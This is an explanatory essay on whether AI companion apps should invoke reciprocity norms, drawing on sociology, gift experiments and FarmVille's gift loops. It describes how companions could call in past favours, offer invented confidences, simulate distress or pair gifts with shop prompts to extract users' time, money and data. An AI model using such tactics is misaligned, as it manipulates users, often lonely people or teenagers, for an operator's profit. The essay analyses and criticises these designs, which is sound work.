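# Should AI companions be allowed to invoke reciprocity norms with their users?

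## What is a reciprocity norm, and how could an AI companion invoke one?

A reciprocity norm is a social rule that people should benefit those who have benefited them. People follow it when they host friends who have had them to dinner, or share something private with someone who has confided in them. Sociologists and anthropologists have written about the rule for more than a century, and experiments suggest that it can strongly influence behavior.

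An AI companion is a conversational AI system that sustains a friendly, romantic or supportive relationship with a user over many sessions. It can offer favours, confidences and presents in almost any quantity, and it can also ask for something back. The operator is the company that runs the companion and profits from its use. Whether operators should be free to build companions that ask for something back depends first on what a reciprocity norm requires and what counts as invoking one.

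### What the norm demands

The usual starting point is *The Norm of Reciprocity* (1960), by the sociologist Alvin Gouldner. Under the norm he describes, people should at minimum help those who have helped them and not injure them. Drawing largely on other scholars' fieldwork, Gouldner hypothesized that every culture has such a norm, much as every culture has an incest taboo, though its concrete forms vary. He was writing about people and human groups, and did not consider a machine as the giver.

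The obligation arises only after someone has conferred a benefit, as when a neighbour owes a favour in return for an earlier one. This separates it from duties that come with a role, such as an employer's contractual duty to pay wages. The philosopher Marcel Hénaff (2010), in *On the Norm of Reciprocity*, treats Gouldner's two demands as an exact statement of the Golden Rule, but the Golden Rule lacks this condition, since it also covers people who have never done anything for us.

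For Gouldner, a recipient owes more when the benefit is more valuable, and its value depends partly on how badly the recipient needed it, how little the giver could spare, whether the giver was thinking of gain, and how freely the giver acted. A user who is lonely at three in the morning may badly need company, but the companion character has no resources to use up, and its operator expects a gain. Messages that mention a sleepless night or something the companion gave up can still portray its help as a sacrifice, and by Gouldner's measure a greater sacrifice creates a larger debt.

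Repayment usually comes later, and until then the recipient is under what Gouldner called a "shadow of indebtedness". The recipient is supposed to stay on good terms with the giver, and breaking off relations looks improper, so the norm gives people in debt a reason to stay as well as a reason to repay. Some customs keep the debt open on purpose. Gouldner describes *vartan bhanji*, a form of ritual gift exchange in Pakistan and parts of India, in which a hostess hands sweets to departing wedding guests. She tells them that five are theirs, meaning that these repay what they once gave her, and then adds a few more that are "mine". At the next occasion, the guests must return the extra sweets and add some of their own, so there is always a debt outstanding.

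Receiving a benefit can produce two easily confused feelings. Gratitude is appreciation of the benefit and the goodwill behind it, with or without a wish to repay. Indebtedness is the uncomfortable feeling of having to repay. Someone can be very grateful for a kindness without feeling pressure to repay it, or can feel that pressure and resent it.

The sociologist Peter Blau (1964), in *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, gave the norm less credit than Gouldner did. He held that people return favours mainly out of self-interest and that the norm merely reinforces this. His example is a man who keeps borrowing a neighbour's tools and never does anything in return. The neighbour stops lending, grows less friendly, trusts him less and complains to the rest of the street. All of that could happen without a norm of reciprocity. The norm adds disapproval, and also guilt if the man has internalised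 it.

The disagreement matters more for companions than for neighbours, because most of Blau's penalties need other people. When a user ignores a companion's favours, no neighbours find out, and the service continues unless the operator has designed the companion to become less friendly. If this is right, a companion's appeal to reciprocity has to rely mostly on users' own belief that they should return favours, which Blau thought secondary.

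### Favours, purchases and plain generosity

Returning a favour differs from paying a bill. In a sale, the parties settle the terms in advance. In Blau's 1964 example, a buyer pays $30,000 for a particular house, and both sides know when the business is finished. Social exchange creates what Blau calls "unspecified obligations". Someone who gives a dinner party expects an invitation at some point and would be put out by the offer of a quick lunch, but cannot bargain over the return, because the guest decides what form it takes.

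Blau adds that only social exchange tends to produce feelings of personal obligation, gratitude and trust. A borrower owes the bank money but feels no debt of gratitude, since the interest covers the bank's costs and risks. But a banker who lends without adequate collateral has also done the borrower a favour.

An app subscription looks like the ordinary mortgage. The user pays the operator a fee for conversation, so they owe nothing more for last night's chat. If the companion then presents the chat as a kindness, it adds a social exchange to a purchase, as the lenient banker did. But the banker took a real risk, and it is hard to say what the operator has added beyond the service it sold. The case of free users is less clear because they have paid no fee, though they may have watched advertisements in exchange for the service.

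Blau distinguishes generosity from social exchange. He counts almsgiving as exchange if the giver does it to receive gratitude and deference, and stops giving to beggars who withhold them. He excludes giving to the poor from conscience, with no expectation of thanks. A single act of giving doesn't reveal which kind it is, because the difference lies in what the giver does when nothing comes back.

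Hénaff also distinguishes trade, which aims at exact equivalence, from gift exchange, which aims at mutual recognition. He takes an example from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who watched strangers at shared tables in cheap restaurants in the south of France. Each diner poured a small flask of wine into the neighbour's glass, and they began to talk, though nobody had more wine than before. Hénaff objects that Gouldner's two demands miss what happened there, because neither diner was helping the other or holding back from harm. The objection is fair, and it matters for AI companions because users may value some exchanges of confidences or presents as a way of being together, without tracking who owes what.

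### Who gains when a user repays

In House Bill 2225, the Washington State Legislature defines an AI companion as a system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Washington enacted the bill in March 2026, the same month Oregon enacted its own companion law, and both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Sustaining a relationship is the feature that matters for reciprocity, because debts of the kind Gouldner describes come from a shared history, and a system that starts afresh each time has no such history.

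*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. It also cites a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, of whom 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% were regular users. Their age matters because Gouldner concedes at the end of his paper that the reciprocity norm cannot apply with full force to children, old people or people with disabilities.

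In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues used five popular apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) as new users would, first without paying and then after buying in-app currency and a subscription. Their observations cover only the early days of use. All five sell subscriptions and have an in-app currency, which users can spend on things such as items for the character or more or better generated content. The currency makes it harder for users to see how much real money they have spent, and it tends to leave them with small balances they can't use elsewhere. HiWaifu also shows a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat.

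Several of the apps also give currency away. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users some the first time they open the app each day, and Paradot and HiWaifu give some for inviting friends. These are gifts in a loose sense, with a fairly obvious commercial purpose.

The six apps studied in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which include Character.ai, Chai and Replika, also make their money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and engagement directly increases their revenue. Users' personal information may have commercial uses too. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they use or share what people tell their chatbots. The FTC noted that companies generally design chatbots to communicate "like a friend or confidant".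 The order was a request for information, not a finding that any company had misused what users told its chatbots.

The relationship involves the user, the character and the operator, but the user sees only the first two. Suppose a user buys a winter coat for an avatar to thank it for its company. The avatar now appears in a coat, and the operator has the money. Between two friends, the person who did the favour also receives the return, but here the user credits the character with the favour and pays the operator.

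### Giving, returning and calling in

An AI companion can take part in reciprocity in three ways. It can give the user something they value. It can give something back, for instance by answering a user's personal story with sympathy or a story of its own. And it can cite what it has given as a reason for the user to give something in return.

Returning is by far the most common, at least on a broad enough definition. Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, argues that relations with conversational agents are reciprocal in structure, since each turn depends on the one before and many of these systems must reply. Banks defines reciprocity as mutually contingent exchange and deliberately leaves out Gouldner's notion of obligation, so a chatbot reciprocates with every message. This may well be the right way to describe the conversation, but it doesn't establish what the user owes, because things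 can respond to each other without any obligation, as a thermostat and a heater do.

A person invokes the reciprocity norm by calling in past favours. In Gouldner's account, one person claims a right, the other refuses, and the first replies with a reminder to "remember all that I have done for you" and repay the debt. The reminder, as he describes it, adds a second reason to fulfil a duty that the other person already had. It is not obvious what prior duty a user has towards an AI companion. If there is none, the reminder is the only basis for the companion's request.

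Friends don't usually talk about the favours they do for each other. Gouldner quotes the sociologist William Foote Whyte on two men, Alec and Frank, who never mentioned the services they did for each other while they were friends. Once they had quarrelled, each complained that the other was not behaving as he should after all that had been done for him. Asking for a favour to be returned also changes who decides what the return will be. Blau leaves that decision to the person making the return, but a companion that asks its user to stay another ten minutes, or to buy a particular item, makes it for them. Aristotle, in a passage Blau quotes at the head of his chapter, describes the man who gives as if to a friend and later complains "as though it had not been a free gift but a loan".

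An appeal to reciprocity is a message or design that states or implies that the user should give something because the companion gave something. An app can imply this by opening a shop window right after the companion gives a present, and a companion can imply it by mentioning last night's kindness just as the user is about to leave. Giving is not an appeal by itself, but an operator can design a gift to prepare for one. The two kinds of gift may look the same when they are given, and an observer could distinguish them only from later messages or the operator's design documents.

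A companion has several things to give:

- favours, such as drafting a difficult letter or keeping someone company at night
- self-disclosures, meaning that it tells the user something personal, which in a companion's case is invented
- virtual gifts, such as a picture, an item or some in-app currency
- concessions, where it gives way on something it had asked for
- claimed care, such as a message that it worried about the user all day.

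In return, an AI companion can ask for time, personal information, money or loyalty, which here means keeping a subscription, staying away from rival apps and recruiting friends. Gouldner distinguishes repayment in kind, such as a secret for a secret, from repayment with something different that the parties consider equal in value. In both cases the participants judge what is equal, so a user who believes a companion's invented secret may feel obliged to share a real one.

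Claimed care is easy to confuse with soliciting care, in which a companion claims to have needs that the user should meet. "I looked after you" refers to a past benefit, while "I'll be lonely without you" refers to a need and would mean the same thing if the companion had never done anything for the user. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that apps that simulate the AI's distress make it harder to leave because they draw on users' motives to care for others as well as their attachment. Gouldner's norm is not needed to explain that effect. A single message can combine both kinds of appeal, as when a companion mentions last night's support and then says how sad it is.

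### Six test cases

The following cases are invented. None describes a particular product.

- (A) A companion writes a poem for its user and asks for nothing.
- (B) A companion tells its user an invented secret and then asks for one of the user's.
- (C) A user says goodbye. The companion replies by recalling that it "stayed up" with the user last night.
- (D) A companion gives its user a virtual necklace. The app then opens a shop where the user can buy the companion a present.
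- (E) In an app for practising social skills, the companion points out that the user never asks about its day.
- (F) A user has set up a romance story with a companion, in which the characters exchange presents.

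## How strongly do favours and gifts oblige people?

People who have received a favour or a gift are more likely to do what the giver wants, even if they never asked for it and can see why they got it. Psychologists and economists have shown this mostly in brief encounters between strangers, with little at stake. The effect is weaker when people have to reciprocate with their own money, can fade within weeks, and can reverse when the giver mentions the debt. The recipients in these experiments believed they were dealing with other people, so the results don't show whether anyone feels the same towards a machine.

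### Repaying a stranger

The psychologist Dennis Regan published the best-known experiment on the subject in 1971. Propaganda for Change's *Cheers to that. The Reciprocity effect in action* (2015), a post on a student blog at the University of Warwick, describes how it worked. Each of the 81 participants, all men from Stanford University, rated paintings alongside Regan's assistant, who was posing as a fellow participant. Before the session a phone rang, and the assistant answered it either pleasantly or rudely, to give the participant a reason to like or dislike him. During a break the assistant left the room. He returned either with two bottles of Coke, one of which he gave to the participant, saying he had bought it for him, or with nothing. A third group of participants got a Coke from the experimenter.

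The assistant then asked the participant to buy raffle tickets to fund a new gym at his high school. Participants bought an average of 1.73 tickets if he had given them a Coke, 1.08 if the experimenter had, and 0.92 if nobody had. A generous mood from the free drink can't explain the gap between 1.73 and 1.08, because both groups got a Coke. Participants bought slightly more from the pleasant assistant than from the rude one, but the difference was not statistically significant. They apparently felt they should repay him whether or not they liked him.

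Some people who return a favour may only want to avoid looking mean in front of the person who did it. *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance* (Whatley, Webster and colleagues, 1999) tested this with 166 undergraduates. The researchers did some of the students a small favour and later asked all of them to comply with a request. Some students expected the person who had done the favour to find out whether they complied, and others expected that person never to know. The favour raised compliance in both cases, and compliance was higher overall when students expected the other person to find out.

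So people repay partly for the sake of appearances and partly because they think they should. This bears on Gouldner and Blau's disagreement about why people return favours. Most of the penalties Blau described, such as a neighbour's coolness or complaints to the rest of the street, apply only if someone discovers the ingratitude. The students in the secret condition faced no such penalties, but the favour still influenced them, which suggests that Blau underestimated the internalised norm. A companion's user is nearly in the secret condition, because no acquaintance need ever know whether they stay or pay, although the app registers it.

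### Returning a concession

Backing down can create an obligation too. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request that the other person will almost certainly refuse, then a smaller one. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues, who studied the technique in 1975, argued that the retreat looks like a concession, so people feel they should concede something in return.

In the first of Cialdini's 1975 experiments, his assistants asked 72 students at Arizona State University to spend two hours at the zoo looking after some young offenders. Some of the students had first refused to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two years. Half of them agreed to the zoo trip, against 17% of those who heard only about the zoo. Oliver Genschow, a psychologist who later repeated the work, describes the original on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

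For *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021), Genschow, Westfal and colleagues put the same requests to 410 people on the University of Cologne campus and reported compliance rates "similarly high" to those of 1975. People who had refused the large request agreed to the zoo request more often than people who heard only that request, and more often than people who had first heard another small request, so merely being asked twice doesn't explain the result.

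People may instead agree because two hours at a zoo sounds like very little after two years at a detention centre, not because they owe anything. Genschow and colleagues think their data favour reciprocity, but the technique is still weaker evidence for a norm than Regan's experiment, in which somebody actually received something. The technique is relevant to companions because they can make a concession without giving anything up, for example by asking a user to stay all night and then settling for ten minutes.

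### When the recipient sees through the gift

Participants in Regan's experiment could see the Coke as a simple kindness. A business gift is harder to see that way. A supplier who sends a purchasing manager a bottle of wine hopes for favourable treatment, and the manager knows it. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) simulated this situation in a laboratory with students in Munich.

Each round involved two producers, a client, and a decision maker who chose one of the producers' products on the client's behalf. Each product was a lottery that paid the client one of two equally likely amounts, for instance 5 or 11 tokens for one product and 3 or 17 for the other. The chosen producer earned 16 tokens and the other earned nothing. The decision maker earned 20 tokens whichever product they chose, and was instructed to act in the client's best interest.

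Before the choice, one of the producers received an extra token and could keep it or pass it to the decision maker, who would then receive two. Producers decided before they knew what their products were worth, so a gift could not signal quality. Partners were anonymous and changed in each of the 20 rounds, and neither the producers nor the client learned which product the decision maker had picked. The decision maker therefore could not gain by returning the favour or be punished for ignoring it.

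In Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment, decision makers chose a product on behalf of a client. When gifts were impossible, they chose the product the client would have preferred in 92% of cases. They chose the potential giver's product 34% of the time, because it was more often the worse one. When gifts were allowed, they chose it 68% of the time after receiving a gift and 21% of the time when the producer had kept the token instead of giving it. In some rounds, the potential giver's product paid six tokens less on average and was so much worse that no sensible buyer would want it. Decision makers still chose it in almost half of these cases after a gift, compared with less than a tenth when gifts were impossible.

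The recipients knew that the gifts were meant to influence them. On a scale from 1 (fully agree) to 6 (do not agree at all), their average answer was 1.42 to the statement that the producer wanted to influence them. They tended to disagree that the producer wanted to be nice (3.92). The producers described their own motives in much the same way. Most decision makers (62.5%) also admitted that the gifts had strongly affected them. They guessed that they had served their client's preference 64.0% of the time, close to the true figure of 63.9%, though they thought other decision makers had done worse.

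This result matters most for the question of AI companions because it means people can recognise a gift as an attempt to influence them and still reciprocate. It is also hard to explain with theories in which people repay good intentions, since the recipients saw no particularly good intentions here.

It is less clear how the recipients felt. Among those who admitted that the gift had influenced them, two-thirds strongly agreed that they liked the giver better, about half that the giver deserved the sale, and only a fifth that they felt obliged to buy. These percentages come from very few people, since the main version of the experiment had just 24 decision makers. Still, they suggest that a gift can influence people by making them like the giver at least as much as by making them feel indebted.

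Malmendier and Schmidt explain their results by proposing that a gift creates a bond. In their model, people care about their own payoff plus a weighted sum of everyone else's, and an unexpectedly generous act increases the weight on the person who did it. Suppose a decision maker starts out caring equally about the client and both producers. One producer will earn 16 tokens and the other nothing whichever is chosen, so only the client's interest affects the decision. Now suppose one producer gives a gift, and choosing that producer would leave the client six tokens worse off. The decision maker will favour the giver if the weight on the giver is more than 1 + 6/16, or about 1.4, times the weight on anyone else, so a moderate increase in sympathy can lead to a bad decision for the client.

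### Who pays, who knows and how much

Malmendier and Schmidt also varied the set-up. In one version, there was no client and decision makers bought the product for themselves. In another, the client learned about the gift and the choice. In a third, the gift was three times as large. The table shows how often decision makers chose the potential giver's product. For comparison, they chose it in 34% of cases when no gifts were possible.

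| Situation | Gift given | Gift withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Client bears the cost | 68% | 21% |
| Decision maker bears the cost | 55% | 29% |
| Client learns of the gift and the choice | 65% | 21% |
| Gift three times as large, client bears the cost | 50% | too few cases |

The version in which people bought for themselves is closest to the position of a companion's user, who normally spends their own time and money. In that version, the gift still swayed decisions when the giver's product was as good as the other or slightly worse. When it was six tokens worse, which made repaying the giver expensive, the effect disappeared and fewer than 5% chose it. This is somewhat reassuring about large purchases, but less so about small requests, such as staying a few minutes longer. A user who spends someone else's money, such as a teenager buying presents for a companion on a parent's card, looks more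 like the decision maker in the first row.

Telling the client about the gift made almost no difference. Malmendier and Schmidt conclude that disclosure alone is a poor remedy, because a recipient who feels a bond with the giver sees little in it to be ashamed of. This result only covers disclosure to a client who had no power to punish anyone. The recipients knew about the gift in every version, so the experiment didn't test the effect of warning them. It does offer indirect evidence that a warning might not help, since the recipients had already worked out the gift's purpose for themselves and reciprocated anyway.

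The larger gift had less effect than the small one. Decision makers may have given less credit for it because they expected it, since 92% of producers passed it on, against about 71% for the small gift. It may also have looked too much like a bribe, which some decision makers resisted. The difference in effect was only marginally significant, and Malmendier and Schmidt cite a field experiment by the economist Armin Falk (2007) that found the opposite. A charity sent letters to 10,000 potential donors. Enclosing a small gift increased the frequency of donations by 17%, and a large one by 75%. Donors may see a charity's gift differently from a salesman's, but the experiment suggests that small gifts don't always have the stronger effect.

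The research grew before publication, and the final version involved 740 students, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *You owe me* (2017). The journal version of *You Owe Me* (2017) again concludes that small gifts strongly affect even people who understand the intention behind them, and that being open about gifts and limiting their size may not help.

### Gratitude, debt and the mention of debt

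Gratitude and indebtedness often occur together, but they respond to different things. Adams and Miller (2022) describe a survey by Peng and colleagues (2018) in which people's gratitude depended on how much a favour had helped them, while their indebtedness depended mainly on how much the other person had given up to do the favour.

Adams and Miller found something similar when they asked 128 Americans to recall a time when a close friend's help made them feel grateful or, for another group, indebted. Those writing about indebtedness more often mentioned the friend's effort (46% against 25%), and those writing about gratitude more often mentioned what the help had meant to them (51% against 31%). This fits Gouldner's view that a greater sacrifice creates a greater debt. It also suggests why a companion's wording might matter, since "I stayed up with you" is about the companion's supposed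 effort and "I'm glad you got some sleep" is about the user's benefit.

Psychologists disagree about whether gratitude or indebtedness leads people to return favours. In Adams and Miller's survey, only indebtedness predicted whether people had returned the help or meant to. In an earlier laboratory study by Jo-Ann Tsang (2007), which they describe, both feelings predicted how many raffle tickets people gave to someone who had done them a favour, but gratitude was the better predictor. The survey can't settle the question because people answered from memory and had to decide what "gratitude" and "indebtedness" meant.

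When a giver visibly expects something in return, people can feel more indebted but less willing to repay. Watkins and colleagues (2006) asked people to imagine that a friend had helped them move house. In one version the friend expected nothing, in another a thank-you note, and in a third both a note and a favour in return. As the expectations increased, people said they would feel more indebted and less grateful, and would be less likely to help the friend later.

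Adams and Miller suspected that the friend in the demanding version came across as selfish. They gave the same story to 200 people and added a version in which the same demand was a custom in the group of friends, where people who receive help send thanks and return the favour.

With the custom, people were as grateful and as willing to help as when the story mentioned no expectation. With the selfish friend, they were less grateful and less willing to help, but felt no more indebted than with no expectation mentioned (3.51 against 3.53 on a scale from 0 to 5). This goes against the idea that a visible expectation turns gratitude into debt. Indebtedness changed only when the friend clearly wanted nothing back. It then fell to 3.00, and people remained just as willing to help.

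Imagined help is cheap, so Adams and Miller also ran a game for real money with 108 people online. Each participant received 30 cents from a partner who had a dollar to divide, and then had a dollar of their own to divide. For half of the participants, the partner's gift came with the message "you totally owe me now". These participants gave back significantly less than those who got no message, and liked the partner less. (The partner was in fact a program, but Adams and Miller excluded the two people who doubted that it was human.)

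This seems to contradict the Munich results, where people repaid givers whose motives they saw through. The most likely explanation is that the Munich producers couldn't say anything to the recipients, whereas the partner in the online game kept 70 cents, gave away 30, and then explicitly claimed a debt. People seem to tolerate an ulterior motive more readily than a demand to repay a gift. Such a demand can easily provoke what psychologists call reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be taking away one's freedom to choose.

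If the same holds for companions, the crudest appeals to reciprocity may be the least effective. A companion that tells its user "after all I've done for you" risks provoking the same reaction as the online partner did. Like the Munich producers, a companion that gives the user a necklace just before a shop window opens leaves the user to make the connection. A remark that friends look after each other resembles the custom in Adams and Miller's story, which people didn't mind. None of these studies involved a companion, so this is only a prediction, but the appeals users find most offensive may not be the ones that influence them most.

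### Favours that fail and debts that expire

Some favours produce no return. In a much-cited experiment, Bartlett and DeSteno (2006) found that people who had received help from a stranger later spent more time helping that stranger with a tedious task, apparently out of gratitude. In *Gratitude, indebtedness, and reciprocity*, a replication that also measured indebtedness, receiving help didn't lead people to give more help, and neither gratitude nor indebtedness was associated with what they did. This is one failure against several successes, but it is a reason not to assume that repayment is automatic.

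Obligations can also lapse. Coglode's *Reciprocity Decay* summarises a field study by Chuan, Kessler and Milkman (2018) of 18,515 former patients of a university hospital who received a letter asking for a donation. A delay of about 30 days after the visit reduced the donation rate by 30%, and longer delays reduced it further. Hospital care isn't a gift in the usual sense, and after a month the patients may have been less grateful, less indebted or just less interested in hospitals. Whatever the reason, requests are more successful soon after the benefit, and an app can make one within seconds.

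How long a favour obliges someone depends on where they live. *The Importance of Timing in Reciprocity* (2018) compares Indians and Americans, and finds that the obligation to a helper ended with time for Americans but not for Indians. Much of this research relies on Stanford students and American online workers, so it may be a poor guide to how users elsewhere would respond to a reminder of an old favour.

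### From single favours to long relationships

Most of these experiments were designed to exclude ongoing relationships. Malmendier and Schmidt changed everyone's partners after each round so that nobody could hope for a favour later. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of a gift, but AI companions sustain a relationship over many sessions, and gifts may oblige people differently in long relationships.

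Adams and Miller, drawing on the sociologist Linda Molm, argue that the open terms Blau saw in social exchange are useful to friends. Because nobody can be sure a favour will be returned, returning it shows commitment and builds trust. Their survey modestly supports this. People who felt more indebted to a friend for help also tended to feel closer to that friend, and the correlation (0.23) was about as strong as the one between gratitude and closeness (0.26). So a sense of debt between friends needn't be a sign of trouble. The survey can't show whether debt brings people closer or whether people accept bigger favours from those they are already close to.

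Some lasting relationships hardly involve debts. Unity Lansing's *What Friendships are Really About* describes osotua, a kind of lifelong partnership known from the Maasai of East Africa, in which people ask for help only when they are in need and their partners give if they can. In a computer model of such partnerships, both partners survived more often than when they kept track of who owed what. An AI companion has no such needs, so it would have to invent them to invoke this kind of bond, which would be soliciting care.

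The experiments with strangers may therefore overstate the effect of a single favour between people who no longer keep track of favours. They may also understate the effect of getting help from the same source every night for months, when the recipient would be sorry to lose it. In Malmendier and Schmidt's model, a daily gift would gradually lose its effect, because people give little credit for what they already expect. By the same logic, a giver who suddenly stopped would lose much of the goodwill.

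## How did social games make money from returned gifts?

A social game is a free game on a social network in which friends help each other progress. FarmVille, which Zynga launched on Facebook in 2009, was the most popular in its day. Players grew crops on a cartoon farm and sent each other trees and animals. The gifts were free to send, but they brought recipients back to the game, where a small share of players spent real money. Unlike the laboratory experiments, FarmVille involved favours between people who mostly knew each other and played for months. The game only delivered the gifts, and players owed any favour in return to a human friend, so FarmVille is indirect evidence about AI companions.

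### From a free gift to a sale

Jamie Madigan, who writes the website Psychology of Games, described in 2010 how FarmVille's gifts kept circulating:

1. A player chooses a free item and sends it to a friend.
2. The friend gets a notification on Facebook.
3. The friend opens the game to accept the item, which is useful there. If the friend doesn't play yet, the link leads towards installing the game.
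4. The friend sends something back, and perhaps stays to play for a while.
5. The return gift produces a new notification, and the loop starts again.

Other designers copied the loop and made it quicker. Michael Fergusson, the head of a small games company, told colleagues in *Game Design and the Reciprocity Effect in Social Games* (2010) that the aim of his version was "a cycle of social obligation". In his company's racing game on Facebook, the first screen invited players to send gifts, and accepting one took the recipient straight to the page for returning it.

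Nobody pays anything in these five steps. According to Zynga's *Form S-1*, filed in 2011 before the company sold shares to the public, Zynga earned $575 million from its games in 2010, mostly by selling virtual goods, and $23 million from advertising. A small percentage of players accounted for nearly all of its revenue. Mark Pincus, the chief executive, had earlier said that one to two percent of players paid. Most people who accepted a gift were therefore useful to Zynga only as company for paying players, as possible future customers, or as recruiters. Zynga acquired most of its players without paying for advertising.

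Some sales were closely tied to the gifts. Liszkiewicz (2010) wrote in *Cultivated Play* that players could hardly advance without at least eight "neighbours", friends who also played, unless they spent real money. Zynga also sold expensive presents, such as a $50 "diamond ring" for Valentine's Day that permanently protected the recipient's crops from withering (The Independent, *Welcome to FarmVille*). A free tree would seem a poor return for that, and Madigan thought the real money came from players who felt they had to answer a paid gift with another.

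Returned gifts could make money even if few of them led to a purchase. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a player has 30 friends who each send a gift every three days. On an average day, the player opens the game to collect ten gifts and sends ten back. If one return gift in five brings in a friend who would otherwise have stayed away that day, the player causes two extra visits a day, or 60 a month. If one visit in a hundred includes a $5 purchase, those 60 visits earn the operator $3, even though the player has never spent anything.

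The result depends heavily on how often a return gift brings a friend back. If only one in twenty does, the player causes 15 extra visits a month, which earn 75 cents.

### Did players stay because they owed each other?

A. J. Patrick Liszkiewicz, an artist who taught media studies in Buffalo, thought that obligation explained FarmVille's popularity. In January 2010, when FarmVille had more than 73 million players, he argued that they could hardly be playing for the game itself. Harvesting, ploughing and replanting a modest field took almost 600 mouse clicks, and players paid to skip the work. A player who planted pumpkins at noon had to return at eight that evening or risk losing them.

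Liszkiewicz's explanation draws on the French sociologist Marcel Mauss, who held that every gift comes with a duty to give something back. Turning a present down is impolite, and accepting one without repaying it is worse. Liszkiewicz concluded that FarmVille's players kept playing because they were polite. His mother had joined because a friend asked her to. She needed neighbours in the game, so she recruited his father, two of her sisters, his fiancée and him, and they all began to recruit their own friends. He complained that players' obligations to each other benefited a company that had no such obligation to them.

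One family's story shows that people can start playing out of obligation, but not how often they do. The rest of the argument depends on ruling out other reasons for playing, so it fails if people simply enjoyed a game that Liszkiewicz found dull. Several players said they did, in comments on a summary of his essay at The Society Pages. One had ignored the social features because they distracted from building a beautiful farm. Another had filled her list of neighbours with strangers and felt no need to be polite to them, though she added that others might drop players who never gave anything back. Being dropped is one of the penalties Blau had in mind, and it can motivate players to return gifts even if they feel no guilt.

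Surveys of players give Liszkiewicz little support either. Wohn and Lee (2013), in *Players of facebook games and how they play*, surveyed 164 people and found that more of them played to cope with stress or pass the time than for social purposes. The two social motives were finding common ground with people they knew and "design-driven reciprocal behavior", which means returning gifts and favours because the game is built around them. In an early account of this research, *Why people play social network games*, Wohn (2010) reported low average agreement with both motives and suggested that people may have given gifts only because the game forced them to. A separate survey by Lee, Lee and Choi, summarised in NeoAcademic's *Why Do People Play Online Social Games?* (2012), also found that players did not say they played to be social.

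Some evidence supports the other side. The University of Florida's *Facebook Gamers Play for Human Connection* describes a survey of 129 people who played games like FarmVille, in which heavy players played to build and maintain relationships. Heavy players may well differ from other players.

All these surveys asked why people play in general, not why they open the game on a given day. A man who plays because he is bored may still log in one evening because his cousin sent him a cow. People may also respond to a gift without describing the response as an obligation, as many did in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment. So Liszkiewicz probably claimed too much. More likely, gifts brought extra visits and new recruits to a game that most people played for other reasons.

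### Gifts as dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users' choices or information for the designer's benefit and against the user's welfare. In *Dark Patterns in the Design of Games*, Zagal, Björk and Lewis (2013) proposed a definition for games. A dark pattern in a game is a design that the creator uses intentionally to cause players a negative experience, without their consent and against their best interests. The consent condition excludes a game that gives electric shocks to people who choose to play it. The best-interests condition excludes the fake messages about crashes and deleted files in the horror game *Eternal Darkness*. Players don't agree to those messages in advance, but they came to be scared, and the messages make the game scarier.

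Zagal and colleagues sort dark patterns by what players lose: time, money or social capital, which is roughly the value of their standing and relationships. One social pattern is the "social pyramid scheme", in which players need to recruit friends to make progress and are rewarded for doing so. Liszkiewicz's mother is the main example. Zagal and colleagues object that friends who accept may keep playing only because they feel obliged, and must then recruit others, but they don't object to the invitation itself.

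The other social pattern is impersonation. In *SimCity Social*, one of the researchers saw the message "Betty sent you a gift". Betty was a real Facebook friend, but the game had only used her name in a tutorial about gifts. A player could therefore have felt grateful to her for a gift she never sent.

By this definition, a gift loop is a dark pattern when it keeps people playing against their interests and its designer meant it to. Two friends who enjoy a game and swap presents in it are not caught in one. Outsiders usually find it hard to establish a designer's intentions, but Fergusson published his. He also warned colleagues that the sense of obligation could be "intensely irritating".

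Zagal and colleagues add that a pattern stops being dark once players understand its effects well enough to consent to it. This may be too generous to designers. The decision makers in the Munich experiment understood what the gifts were for and still favoured the giver, and Zagal and colleagues concede that people find it hard to act against biases they know they have. A player can understand a gift loop and still feel bad about not returning a friend's gift.

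### Why the gifts lost their force

In FarmVille's case, though, familiarity did seem to weaken the sense of obligation that gifts created. Madigan's article opens with a friend begging everyone on Facebook to stop sending presents from FarmVille and similar games. Recipients could see that the sender had given up nothing, and people's sense of debt depends largely on how much the giver sacrificed.

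In *Harnessing the Psychology of Gifting*, published by Mobile Free to Play, a designer of the Facebook game *Pearl's Peril* reports that players valued its gifts but didn't feel obliged to log in to keep the exchange going. The game created the gifts "out of thin air", and players could send them from many places on the screen. In interviews, players compared the exchange to saying hello to a colleague. The designer contrasts this with *Clash of Clans*, where players give each other troops that they have spent resources on and could have used themselves. Everyone in a clan can see how much each member has given and received, and clans expel members who don't give enough. This is one designer's judgement rather than a controlled comparison, and *Clash of Clans* players both give up troops and risk expulsion, so it is hard to say which of the two makes them give.

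A gift loop like FarmVille's shrinks quickly when people stop replying. If recipients return a fraction r of the gifts they get, each new gift starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − r) gifts, including the first. The average chain is ten gifts long when people return 90% of gifts, but only two when they return half.

Facebook then cut off the notifications. Many of its users didn't play games and were tired of hearing about them. In *Continuing to Simplify Facebook*, Grimaldi (2010) announced that the company would stop delivering notifications from applications on 1 March 2010, as part of an effort to make notifications "less spammy". Developers could still show a counter or ask users for permission to email them. In September, Morgenstern (2010) announced in *Making Games on Facebook Better* that Facebook would show news of a game only to people who already used it, except for an occasional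 item about several friends starting to play. According to The Sociable's *Facebook improves user experience around social gaming* (2010), the company said it did this because users were deleting tens of millions of irrelevant application posts every day.

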